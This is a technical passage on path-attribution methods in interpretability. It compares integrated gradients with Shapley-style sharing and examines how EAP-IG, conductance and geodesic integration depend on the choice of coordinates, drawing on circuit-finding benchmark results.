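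The bounds make it possible to find the path by repeatedly correcting a guess. Each round computes the slopes along the current guess and uses them to adjust the coordinates' speeds. Under the conditions, each round reduces the distance to the true path by at least a fixed factor.

The method fails for M = x + y at a site with a third coordinate z that has no effect, because no rescaling can give z a slope of 1. Wang and Zhu note that adding a small term εz makes the method work and gives z the share ε. They conjecture that a similar small adjustment is always possible if the slopes have positive bounds. Neural networks violate the assumptions much more severely, since their slopes can be negative and ReLU makes them zero over whole regions. The method shows that ordinality and proportional sharing are compatible in principle, but researchers can't apply it directly to a typical site.

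### When the two rules agree

Integrated gradients and Shapley–Shubik always agree when M is multilinear, meaning that it is a sum of products in which each coordinate appears at most once. Write dᵢ for the distance that coordinate i has moved from its old value. A multilinear M is then a constant plus terms of the form

c · d₁d₂⋯dₖ.

On the straight line, every dᵢ grows in proportion to t. The term's slope in each of its k coordinates is therefore proportional to tᵏ⁻¹, and integrating it gives each coordinate 1/k of the term. Under Shapley–Shubik, the term stays at zero until the last of its k coordinates changes. Each coordinate is last in 1/k of the orders, so it again receives 1/k of the term. Both rules are additive, so their shares agree for all of M.

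Adding functions of single coordinates preserves the agreement, because both rules give each coordinate the change in its own function. Sun and Sundararajan also prove the converse, that if the two rules agree for every pair of old and new activations, M must be a multilinear function plus functions of single coordinates.

They illustrate the multilinear case with a firm's spending on foreign goods, which is the product of the amount, the price and the exchange rate. If the amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, spending rises by 86.

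| | Amount | Price | Exchange rate | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slope at the final point times change | 18 | 82.5 | 30 | 130.5 |
| Integrated gradients and Shapley–Shubik | 8.58 | 62.33 | 15.08 | 86 |

Whether integrated gradients matches the Shapley value depends on the coordinates, because a multilinear function may no longer be multilinear after a nonlinear rescaling. Sprumont's cost function is multilinear in A's distance and B's travel time but not in the two distances, so the two rules agree only when B's coordinate is time.

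Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use a more extreme case to argue for integrated gradients. For M = x¹⁰⁰y, with both coordinates moving from 0 to 2, integrated gradients assigns 100/101 of the total to x, whereas the Shapley value assigns it ½. They call the equal division naive because the calculation multiplies by x a hundred times and by y only once. However, if we use x¹⁰⁰ as the coordinate instead of x, M is a product of two coordinates and integrated gradients also assigns ½ to each. The exponent therefore justifies an unequal division only if x is the right coordinate to use.

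A result by the game theorist Guillermo Owen generalizes the relation between the rules. Applying integrated gradients to the multilinear function that matches M at every combination of old and new coordinate values gives the Shapley value of M. At a fraction t along the line, this function equals the average of M when each coordinate independently takes its new value with probability t. Shapley–Shubik can therefore be seen as integrated gradients with random mixtures of old and new coordinates in place of intermediate activations. These mixtures don't depend on how each coordinate is scaled.

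### Rotations and the case for the straight line

Researchers who work with vectors may care more about rotations than about rescaling single coordinates. *Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses rotations to argue for using integrated gradients to measure how strongly features in one layer affect features in the next.

The argument starts from four common requirements: completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and zero shares for coordinates with no effect. Many path attributions satisfy these, so the post adds a fifth requirement that when the coordinates are rotated so that one axis points from the old activation to the new one, the coordinate along that axis should receive the whole total, because it is the only one that changes. The straight-line path meets this requirement because it moves only along that axis.

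A path that changes x first and y second can give a nonzero share to a coordinate that has the same value at both endpoints. For example, if M = x², patching from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has a total effect of 1. The same path can be described with one coordinate along the diagonal and another perpendicular to it. The path leaves the diagonal and returns, so the perpendicular coordinate starts and ends at 0, but it receives a share of −½ and the diagonal coordinate receives 3/2.

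Shapley–Shubik fails the requirement if the curve stays fixed during the rotation. But if a researcher reapplies the Shapley–Shubik rule in the rotated coordinates, only the diagonal coordinate has different old and new values, so it receives the whole total. The requirement therefore singles out the straight line only if researchers must use the same curve in every rotated coordinate system.

With that assumption, the proof is short. A path that is monotone in every rotated coordinate system must be monotone in the one whose first axis points from a to a'. In that system, every other coordinate has the same value at both ends of the path, so it must stay constant, and the path is straight.

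The argument can't be extended to nonlinear coordinates. For any smooth curve from a to a' that keeps moving and doesn't cross itself, there are coordinates in which it runs along a single axis. Requiring that axis to receive the whole total would then favour that curve instead. Apollo Research considers only rotations because hidden activations are vectors in a space without an obvious preferred basis. This is a good reason for the residual stream, which transformer components read and write through matrices. It is weaker for neurons, because an activation function acts on each neuron separately and so picks out the neurons' own axes. Researchers also encounter a nonlinear change of coordinates in practice when they switch between a neuron layer's pre-activations and post-activations.

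Consistency under rotation has a drawback for single prompts, as Apollo Research acknowledges in the discussion below the post. In some basis, the direction of the activation itself always receives the whole total. Searching for the most important direction one prompt at a time would therefore turn every activation into its own feature. To find directions that a network uses repeatedly, researchers have to combine many prompts. Apollo Research takes the root mean square of each share over the data, which prevents positive and negative shares from cancelling but gives up completeness.

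### Objections to completeness and to the baseline

A commenter on the post doubted that completeness is desirable and suspected that no sensible method has it. Apollo Research replied, without much confidence, that attributions need some normalisation and that completeness provides it.

The objection is somewhat persuasive for activation patching. In Sprumont's example, changing A alone has an effect of 1 or 2, depending on B. A share of 5/3 matches neither effect and arises only because the shares must add up to 3. Completeness is useful when the goal is to divide a joint effect, but a researcher who wants to know the effect of patching one coordinate should report the interaction separately instead of dividing it up.

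The same commenter objected that the derivative at the baseline, the activation from which the path starts, shouldn't matter. Integrated gradients uses derivatives at many points along the path, so the one at the baseline has little weight unless the slope changes sharply nearby. Such changes occur, and the choice of coordinates affects how long the path stays near them. In Sprumont's example, the slope at the baseline is infinite with respect to B's distance but 1 with respect to B's travel time.

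The choice of baseline is another problem, and Apollo Research has no principled solution to it. Zero is simple, but it is unclear whether it should also apply to biases that researchers have folded into the activations. Dataset averages are inconsistent between layers. A layer's average activation usually differs from what the layer would compute from the previous layer's average, so the shares don't add up to the next layer's activation measured from its own average. Resampling avoids this inconsistency because both activations come from complete runs, in which each layer's values are computed from the previous layer's, but the researcher still has to choose which run to compare with.

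### Gaps in the uniqueness proofs

Sundararajan and colleagues supported integrated gradients by claiming that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the dummy axiom, and that the straight line is the only path that treats symmetric coordinates equally. Both claims turned out to need further assumptions.

The proof for path methods relied on a theorem by the economist Eric Friedman. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) points out that Friedman's theorem concerns cost functions that never decrease and cost shares that are never negative. A network's output can fall as an activation grows, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative. Once they are, paths that turn back can be used and satisfy all the stated axioms.

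For example, let M = xy, and consider the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) that changes y first and then x. The shares are 1 for x and 0 for y. Continuing around the square, through (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1), and back to (1, 1) leaves the total at 1 but changes the shares to 2 and −1. Each further loop adds 1 to the share of x and subtracts 1 from the share of y. No average of monotone paths gives a negative share here, because M never decreases as either coordinate increases.

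Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that no share may be negative if M never falls as the coordinates move toward their new values. The only methods that satisfy this axiom along with linearity, completeness and the dummy axiom are averages of monotone path attributions, at least for functions with continuous derivatives. They prove this by adding a linear function to M that is steep enough to make the sum non-decreasing, applying Friedman's theorem to the sum, and then subtracting the linear function's shares.

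The symmetry claim fails for a different reason. Symmetry restricts a path only when two coordinates have the same old value and the same new value. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain that a rule can use the straight line in those cases and other curves otherwise. They exclude such rules by requiring affine scale invariance, which means the shares stay the same when we multiply a coordinate by a nonzero constant or shift it, as when converting Fahrenheit to Celsius. If every coordinate changes, such conversions can turn any patch into one from (0, …, 0) to (1, …, 1). All coordinates then share one old value and one new value, so symmetry forces the path to be straight, and it stays straight when we convert back.

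The result of this proof depends on which conversions are permitted. If they are affine, symmetry leads to the straight line. If they include all increasing functions, a single path has to change one coordinate at a time, so it can't treat symmetric coordinates equally. A rule that treats them equally has to average over several orders of changing the coordinates.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also give three other sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients. One includes proportional sharing, another compares coordinates by their slopes per unit, and a third specifies the division for products of powers. A nonlinear rescaling changes sums, slopes and powers, so each set depends on a prior choice of coordinates. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any one method is best for all purposes, and suggest using the axioms to decide where integrated gradients is suitable.

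### Implementation invariance is a different property

Sundararajan and colleagues call an attribution method implementation invariant if it gives the same attributions for any two networks that give the same output for every input, however differently the networks perform the calculation. Integrated gradients has this property because it uses only the gradients of the function the network computes. Implementation invariance does not guarantee that attributions are independent of the coordinate system.

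A coordinate change at the site produces a different function. In Sprumont's example, t₁ + √t₂ + t₁√t₂ and t₁ + u + t₁u, where u = √t₂, describe the same costs but are different functions of their second argument. Integrated gradients would give shares of 5/3 and 4/3 for every program that computes the first function, and 3/2 and 3/2 for every program that computes the second. It therefore satisfies implementation invariance even though its shares change with the coordinates.

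If a researcher rewrites a hidden layer in nonlinear coordinates and adjusts the next layer to compensate, implementation invariance guarantees that the shares assigned to the network's inputs stay the same. The shares assigned at the rewritten layer can still change, because the later computation is now a different function of that layer's coordinates.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* includes the path and the reference point among the choices that define an attribution method, and recommends that researchers report them. At a hidden site, "a straight line between the two activations" specifies a path only if the researcher also states the coordinates. For neurons, this includes stating whether the line runs through pre-activations or post-activations.

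## Integration along input paths and curved paths

Researchers who look for circuits, the small sets of components and connections that carry out a task, need scores for thousands of sites. Running integrated gradients at each site separately takes too long, so they move many sites at once and compute all the scores from the same passes. This changes the path each activation follows and can change which experiment a score estimates.

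### A line at one site, across a layer or between inputs

When only one site's activation moves along a line, the rest of the run changes only downstream of that site, so integrating the gradient along the line gives the exact patching effect.

Marks and colleagues write their formula for one site, but their autoencoders have 64 times as many features as the activation has coordinates, so integrating along a separate line for each feature would be impractical. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) describes the procedure as one set of passes for each group that the model computes in parallel, such as the output of a neuron layer. With one set of passes per group, all the group's features must move together.

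Features in the same group don't feed into one another, but they can still interact later in the model. For M = a₁a₂ and the patch from (1, 1) to (3, 2), moving each coordinate alone gives the exact effects of patching them separately, 2 and 1, while moving both together gives 3 and 2. Because the decoder is linear, the raw activation also moves along a straight line if the error term moves with the features. The shares of the features and the error then add up to the exact effect of replacing the whole activation, for any feature dictionary.

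Marks and colleagues found that ordinary attribution patching was accurate for most features in Pythia-70M, but it underestimated effects in the first neuron layer and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients was much more accurate.

Hanna and colleagues instead draw the line between the inputs, in a method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). An edge is a connection from the output of one component, u, to the input of a later component, v. A transformer starts by turning each token into a vector, its embedding. If x and x' are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, the score of the edge is

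(a'ᵤ − aᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥM(x' + (k/m)(x − x')), with k running from 1 to m.

We run the network on m blends of the two prompts, and ∇ᵥM is the gradient of M with respect to v's input in each run. Hanna and colleagues use a loss equal to −M, which only reverses the sign of the gradient. To score a site instead of an edge, we take the gradient at the site itself.

| Variant | What moves in a straight line | What else changes | Forward and backward passes |
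| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One site | the site's activation | only what is downstream of the site | m for each site |
| One layer | all features of the layer | only what is downstream of the layer | m for each layer |
| EAP-IG | the input embeddings | every activation that depends on the changed words | m in all |

Blending the inputs also makes the Kullback–Leibler divergence usable as a metric for patches into the clean run, because its gradient is usually nonzero at the blends.

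A fourth variant, which Hanna and colleagues found in the code of the circuit-finding program AutoCircuit, directly blends every component's current output with its corrupted output in the same run. The corruption compounds with depth. Suppose each layer copies the one before, and every activation is 0 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run. An equal blend sets the first layer to ½. The second layer receives ½, and blending that with 1 gives ¾. The third layer reaches 7/8, so the deeper layers are almost fully corrupted when the first is only half corrupted.

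### Why the EAP-IG score depends on hidden coordinates

The inputs follow a straight line in EAP-IG, but the hidden activations usually follow a curve. Let a(t) be the activation at a site when the input is a fraction t of the way to its new value. The EAP-IG score of the site, with the sum replaced by an integral, is

δ · ∫₀¹ ∇M(a(t)) dt.

The gradients come from points on the curve, but the formula multiplies their average by the difference between the endpoints. A line integral would multiply each gradient by the velocity a'(t) at the same point. The EAP-IG score therefore isn't a path attribution, and it doesn't have to add up to the change in M.

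For example, let the input x go from 0 to 1, with a = x² and M = a². The exact effect is 1. At a fraction t along the input line, a = t² and the slope of M with respect to a is 2t². The average slope is 2/3 and δ is 1, so the score is 2/3. If we use b = √a as the coordinate instead, then b = t and M = b⁴. The slope with respect to b is 4t³, which averages to 1, so the score is 1.

Other coordinates give other scores. With b = aᵖ, for p between 0 and 2.5, the score is 2/(p(5 − 2p)), which is never below 0.64 and has no upper limit. The disagreement doesn't depend on the square root's infinite slope at 0. If x goes from 1 to 2 instead, the exact effect is 15, and the scores are 14 in a and 15 in √a.

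The line integral averages the product of gradient and velocity, while EAP-IG multiplies their averages. The difference is the covariance of gradient and velocity along the path, summed over the coordinates. In the example, the slope 2t² and the velocity 2t both increase with t, and their covariance is the 1/3 that EAP-IG omits. The covariance is zero if the activation moves at constant velocity or if M is linear in the activation. An affine change of hidden coordinates leaves the EAP-IG score unchanged because it cancels at every t, as in attribution patching.

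Hanna and colleagues score the outputs of attention heads and neuron layers, which are added to the residual stream. The natural coordinate changes there are affine, so nonlinear coordinates are of little concern. Their scores still lack the covariance, though, and anyone who applies EAP-IG to neurons also has to choose between pre-activations and post-activations.

With few points, the score also depends on which end of the line the sum includes. Hanna and colleagues' sum includes the current run and leaves out the replacement run, while Marks and colleagues' formula does the opposite. In the example with x from 0 to 1, where the exact integral is 2/3, five points give a score of 0.48 under the first convention and 0.88 under the second. Hanna and colleagues note that EAP-IG with one point is ordinary edge attribution patching. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026)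 notes that this is not true of the version in a widely used benchmark.

### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, had already derived the line integral for hidden neurons. They start from the integrated gradients of the inputs and use the chain rule to find how much of the attribution flows through a given neuron. Summed over the inputs, this gives the neuron's conductance:

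∫₀¹ ∂M/∂aᵢ(a(t)) · aᵢ'(t) dt.

In the example, the conductance is ∫ 2t² · 2t dt = 1, and in the coordinate √a it is ∫ 4t³ · 1 dt = 1. The conductances in a hidden layer add up to the total change in M, provided that the input affects M only through that layer. Rescaling each neuron separately doesn't change any of them, because it changes the layer's coordinates but not the curve. The path still depends on the input coordinates, because it is a straight line in those coordinates. A researcher has to justify the choice of input coordinates only once for the whole network, not once per site.

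Dhamdhere and colleagues compare conductance with an earlier measure, internal influence, which averages the gradient along the input path without multiplying it by the neuron's change. If a neuron computes −x and the output equals the neuron, raising x from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1. Conductance is also −1, but internal influence is +1. EAP-IG amounts to internal influence multiplied by the neuron's change between the path's endpoints, which corrects the sign in this case.

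Dhamdhere and colleagues computed conductance with several custom operations, and their method scaled badly. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) proved in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that conductance equals a path integral in the hidden layer, which standard gradient operations can compute. EAP-IG already computes the activations and gradients at every blend, so multiplying the gradients by the small steps between blends instead of by δ needs at most one more pass, at the endpoint of the path that its sum leaves out. With finitely many steps, the result still depends slightly on the coordinates. In the example, five steps with the slopes averaged over the two ends of each step give exactly 1 in a and 1.04 in √a.

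Conductance still doesn't estimate the effect of patching one site, because the other sites also change along the path. Suppose two neurons both copy x, and M is their product. As x goes from 0 to 1, each neuron has a conductance of ½. Patching one neuron from 0 to 1 in the run with x = 0 has no effect, since the other neuron is still 0. Patching it from 1 to 0 in the run with x = 1 lowers M by 1. Conductance and the integral form of EAP-IG have the same magnitude in both directions, so neither distinguishes the effect of restoring a component from that of corrupting it.

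Conductance can give a nonzero score to a neuron that has the same activation in both runs. Suppose two neurons have activations a = x and b = 4x(1 − x), and M = ab. Both b and M are 0 at x = 0 and x = 1, but b rises to 1 in between. The conductance is 2/3 for a and −2/3 for b, although patching b only replaces 0 with 0. EAP-IG gives b a score of 0 because it multiplies by the endpoint difference, the same factor that makes it depend on hidden coordinates. But its score for a is 2/3, even though patching a alone has no effect in either run.

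Dhamdhere and colleagues' measurements fit this. For each of 100 images, they selected the ten filters (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern) with the highest conductance and switched them off one at a time, then did the same for the other measures. The correlation between the scores and the resulting changes was 0.79 for conductance, 0.487 for internal influence and 0.92 for the gradient multiplied by the activation, which is, up to sign, attribution patching for zero ablation. They regard the higher correlation of this last measure as an artefact of the test, since switching off one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient. It is still an advantage for anyone who wants to predict the effect of switching off a single filter.

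Conductance scores were better than gradient times activation scores for choosing a set of filters. Over four image classification tasks, classifiers that used the five highest-scoring filters were 68.85% accurate with conductance and 56.94% accurate with gradient times activation. With 20 filters, the gap shrank to about three percentage points.

### How the variants do at finding circuits

Tests of circuit-finding methods also evaluate sets of edges. Hanna and colleagues score all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small and build a circuit from those with large scores. They then run the clean prompt with corrupted activations on every edge outside the circuit. The circuit's faithfulness is 1 if the metric stays at the full model's value on the clean prompt and 0 if it falls to the value on the corrupted prompt.

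They compared EAP-IG, with five points, to edge attribution patching and to exact patching of each edge:

- On the name task, circuits from exact patching quickly passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6.
- On Greater-Than, EAP-IG was ahead of attribution patching by about 0.1 for small circuits, and on naming the country of a capital city by at least 0.2.
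- On subject–verb agreement, attribution patching found completely unfaithful circuits until they had 1,000 edges. It gave too low a score to the edge from the embeddings to the first neuron layer, which the task depends on.
- On naming a category, such as "gems" for diamonds, EAP-IG with the Kullback–Leibler divergence reached full faithfulness at 2,000 edges. Attribution patching was halfway there, and exact patching also did worse than EAP-IG.

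EAP-IG found better circuits, but not because it estimated exact effects more accurately. Its errors were not consistently smaller than attribution patching's, and any difference was tiny compared with the errors themselves. Its scores had a higher linear correlation with the exact effects, above 0.8 on every task. However, attribution patching ranked the full list of edges better, and EAP-IG agreed more closely with exact patching only on roughly the top 50 edges.

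One plausible reason for its success is that the test corrupts nearly all the edges at once, so an edge's gradient in a partly corrupted run may predict the edge's role in the test better than its gradient in the clean run does.

The shape of the path seems to matter little, since EAP-IG did about as well as the slower layer-by-layer method. Any number of points above two gave similar results. Hanna and colleagues also tried averaging two gradients, one from the clean run and one from the corrupted run, and EAP-IG beat this only on subject–verb agreement. The two-gradient average also depends on the coordinates used for the hidden activations. In the example with a = x² and M = a², it gives 1 when computed in a and 2 when computed in √a.

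Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built the benchmark on which Edin and colleagues later tested GIM. They measure faithfulness for circuits that contain from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and compute two scores from the resulting curve:

- CPR (circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve. A high score means that the method finds components that help the model give the right answer.
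- CMD (circuit–model distance) is the area between the curve and 1. A score of 0 means that circuits of every size behave like the full model.

CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out harmful components can outperform the full model. EAP-IG had a CPR of 3.20 on the name task in Gemma 2, which shows that it selects helpful edges well but not that its circuits resemble the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CMD for explaining the whole algorithm behind a behaviour.

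Mueller and colleagues also tested the methods on a small transformer they had trained to use a known circuit. The last column below gives the probability that a method ranks an edge inside that circuit above one outside it. The averages cover 11 combinations of model and task.

| Method | CPR, average | CMD, average | CMD, names, Qwen 2.5 | CMD, hard science questions, Llama 3.1 | Known circuit |
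| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, line between inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, line at each layer | 1.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Exact patching of each edge | not run | not run | 0.49 | not run | 0.28 |

Integrating along the line between inputs gives clearly the best CPR. On CMD, attribution patching is nearly as good on average, and the layer-by-layer version of integration is sometimes the best of the three methods and sometimes the worst. Scores can also vary a lot between test sets. For Llama 3.1 on the hard science questions, integrating between inputs had a CPR of 0.98 on the public test set and 0.31 on the private one, where random circuits scored 0.25.

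On the known circuit, exact patching did worse than random edges, which scored 0.44. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and the effects of single edges may not predict the effect of removing many together. In either case, these tests can't show which gradient method best estimates a patching effect.

The benchmark also scores individual coordinates of hidden vectors. Rotating the residual stream changes these scores and can therefore change which coordinates a method selects. Edge scores are dot products over all coordinates, so a rotation preserves them. On the name task in GPT-2, integrated gradients had a CMD of 0.27 with single coordinates and 0.03 with edges. Mueller and colleagues attribute the poor single-coordinate result to their measure of circuit size, which counts including a node as including all of its outgoing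 edges.

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) studies vectors that make a model refuse requests or stop refusing them. It applies EAP-IG along the straight line from the ordinary activation at one layer to the same activation with the steering vector added. Each point along this line corresponds to the model under weaker steering, so the experiment determines the path at that layer. Activations at later layers still follow curves, and the scores still use endpoint differences. In three models, about 8% to 11% of the edges were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect. Random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10% in the model and task where they were tested.

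### Shortest paths

The integration path can also be a geodesic, a shortest curve between two points under a geometric metric. Such a metric, which is unrelated to the output metric M, is a matrix G at each point that assigns the length √(dᵀGd) to every small step d. The length of a curve is the sum of these lengths. If G is the identity matrix everywhere, geodesics are straight lines and the method is ordinary integrated gradients.

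In new coordinates, the same step is Jd. Its length stays the same if the new matrix is

G̃ = (J⁻¹)ᵀGJ⁻¹.

With this conversion, a geodesic is the same curve in both coordinate systems, and rescaling each coordinate separately doesn't change the shares. If a researcher instead uses the identity matrix in both systems, the geodesics are different curves. Using geodesics therefore doesn't by itself remove the choice of coordinates, because the researcher still has to choose G in some coordinate system or derive it from something that doesn't depend on coordinates.

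*Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) uses the geometry of the data to keep the path close to realistic images. If a generative model produces the images from a list of hidden variables, we can define the length of a step in those variables as the distance the image moves in pixel space. This length doesn't depend on how we label the hidden variables, but it does depend on how we measure distance between images.

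Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, derive the metric from the network being explained. Their method, Geodesic Integrated Gradients, uses G = J_fᵀJ_f, where J_f is the Jacobian of the network's output. For a single output M, this is ∇M∇Mᵀ. Under a coordinate change with Jacobian J, the gradient is multiplied by (J⁻¹)ᵀ, so ∇M∇Mᵀ converts by the rule above. Recomputing the metric from the gradient in any smooth coordinates therefore gives the same geometry.

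However, with a single output, this geometry hardly restricts the path. The length of a small step is |∇M · d|, the amount by which M changes, so the length of a curve is the total amount by which M rises and falls along it. Every curve on which M never reverses direction has the minimum length. For M = xy and the patch from (1, 1) to (2, 3), the straight line has length 5, and so does a path that first raises y from 1 to 6 and then follows the curve xy = 6 to (2, 3). The share given to x is 2 on the straight line and 6 ln 2, about 4.16, on the other path. Moving along a level curve of M adds no length, so we can give x any share we like by choosing different level curves.

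Salek and Enguehard acknowledge that geodesics aren't unique where the gradient is zero, and they regard zero-length movement through flat regions as useful. The example has no flat region, but its geodesics still aren't unique. They also mention adding a small multiple of the identity, εI, to the metric. This gives sliding a nonzero length, but that length is measured by straight-line distance in the coordinates in use. Unless the researcher also converts εI when changing coordinates, the preferred path depends on the coordinates. As ε grows, the path approaches a straight line.

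The approximation for inputs with few dimensions connects each sampled point to its nearest neighbours in straight-line distance and searches for the shortest route through the resulting network. It sets the length of each connection to the size of the gradient multiplied by the size of the step, ignoring the angle between them. A step along a level curve, which should have zero length, therefore gets the same length as an equally large step straight uphill.

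This rule is not invariant even under a change of units. At (1, 1), with M = xy, a small step (h, −h) counts about 1.4 times as much as the step (h, 0). If we measure y in units a tenth as large, the ratio becomes about ten, so the search may choose another route. Ordinary integrated gradients gives the same shares when the units change, so in this respect the approximation is less invariant than the method it is meant to improve.

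For images, Salek and Enguehard adjust a whole path to balance staying close to the straight line against avoiding steep regions. They measure both using straight-line distances in pixel space, and describe the resulting paths as heuristic approximations to geodesics.

### The no-cancellation axiom

Salek and Enguehard want to prevent large positive and negative shares from offsetting each other. Their no-cancellation axiom requires the absolute values of the shares to add up to |M(a') − M(a)|. Together with completeness, this means that no two shares can have opposite signs. They state as a theorem that a path attribution satisfies the axiom if and only if its path is a geodesic of the metric derived from the network.

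Examples contradict the theorem in both directions. For M = x − y and a patch from (0, 0) to (2, 1), the shares are 2 and −1 on every path, because the slopes are constant. Their absolute values add up to 3, but M changes by only 1, so the straight line violates the axiom even though it is a geodesic here. Conversely, for M = x + y, a path that goes from (0, 0) to (2, 2) and back to (1, 1) gives shares of 1 and 1. This satisfies the axiom, but the path is three times as long as the shortest one.

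Whether the axiom holds can also depend on the choice of coordinates. If we use x − y as a single coordinate, it receives the whole change and nothing cancels. Shares with opposite signs are also often correct. Some heads in GPT-2 small make the correct name less likely, and a method that gave them positive shares or none would misdescribe the model.

The experiments concern inputs, not hidden sites. Salek and Enguehard trained a small classifier on points from two interlocking crescents, and its output hardly changed away from the boundary between the classes. Integrated gradients gave very different shares to points with nearly the same output, whereas the geodesic version gave them similar shares. They also masked the pixels with the largest shares in photographs from the Pascal VOC 2012 collection and measured how far the predicted probability fell. The geodesic version did significantly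 better than the other methods they tested, including integrated gradients.

One photograph shows black jets, and the baseline is a black image. Integrated gradients gives an exactly black pixel no share, because the pixel doesn't change. A curved path can give it a share by making it brighter and then dark again, as conductance did for the neuron that started and ended at 0. This share may help to locate an object in a picture, but replacing a black pixel with a black pixel has no effect. Salek and Enguehard's printed formula for the nearest-neighbour version would still give such a pixel a share of zero, because it multiplies the gradients by the endpoint difference, as EAP-IG does.

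### Paths that follow gradients

EAP-GP (2025), a variant of EAP-IG, uses gradients to choose the path between the inputs, to avoid regions where the metric has levelled off. The components of a gradient are rates of change per unit, while those of a step are distances, so the direction of a step along the gradient depends on the units. For M = xy at (1, 1), the gradient is (1, 1), and a step in that direction changes x and y equally. If we halve the unit of y, its value doubles and the gradient becomes (1, ½). In the original units, a step in this direction changes y by a quarter as much as x.

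The same problem affects any rule that moves along a gradient or a difference between two gradients. The path generally changes when individual embedding coordinates are rescaled. It stays the same when the embeddings are rotated, or when they are all multiplied by one number and the rule fixes the length of each step relative to the whole distance. Changing a hidden layer's coordinates doesn't affect the path, because the gradients are taken at the input, but scores at hidden sites can still depend on those coordinates if they use endpoint differences.
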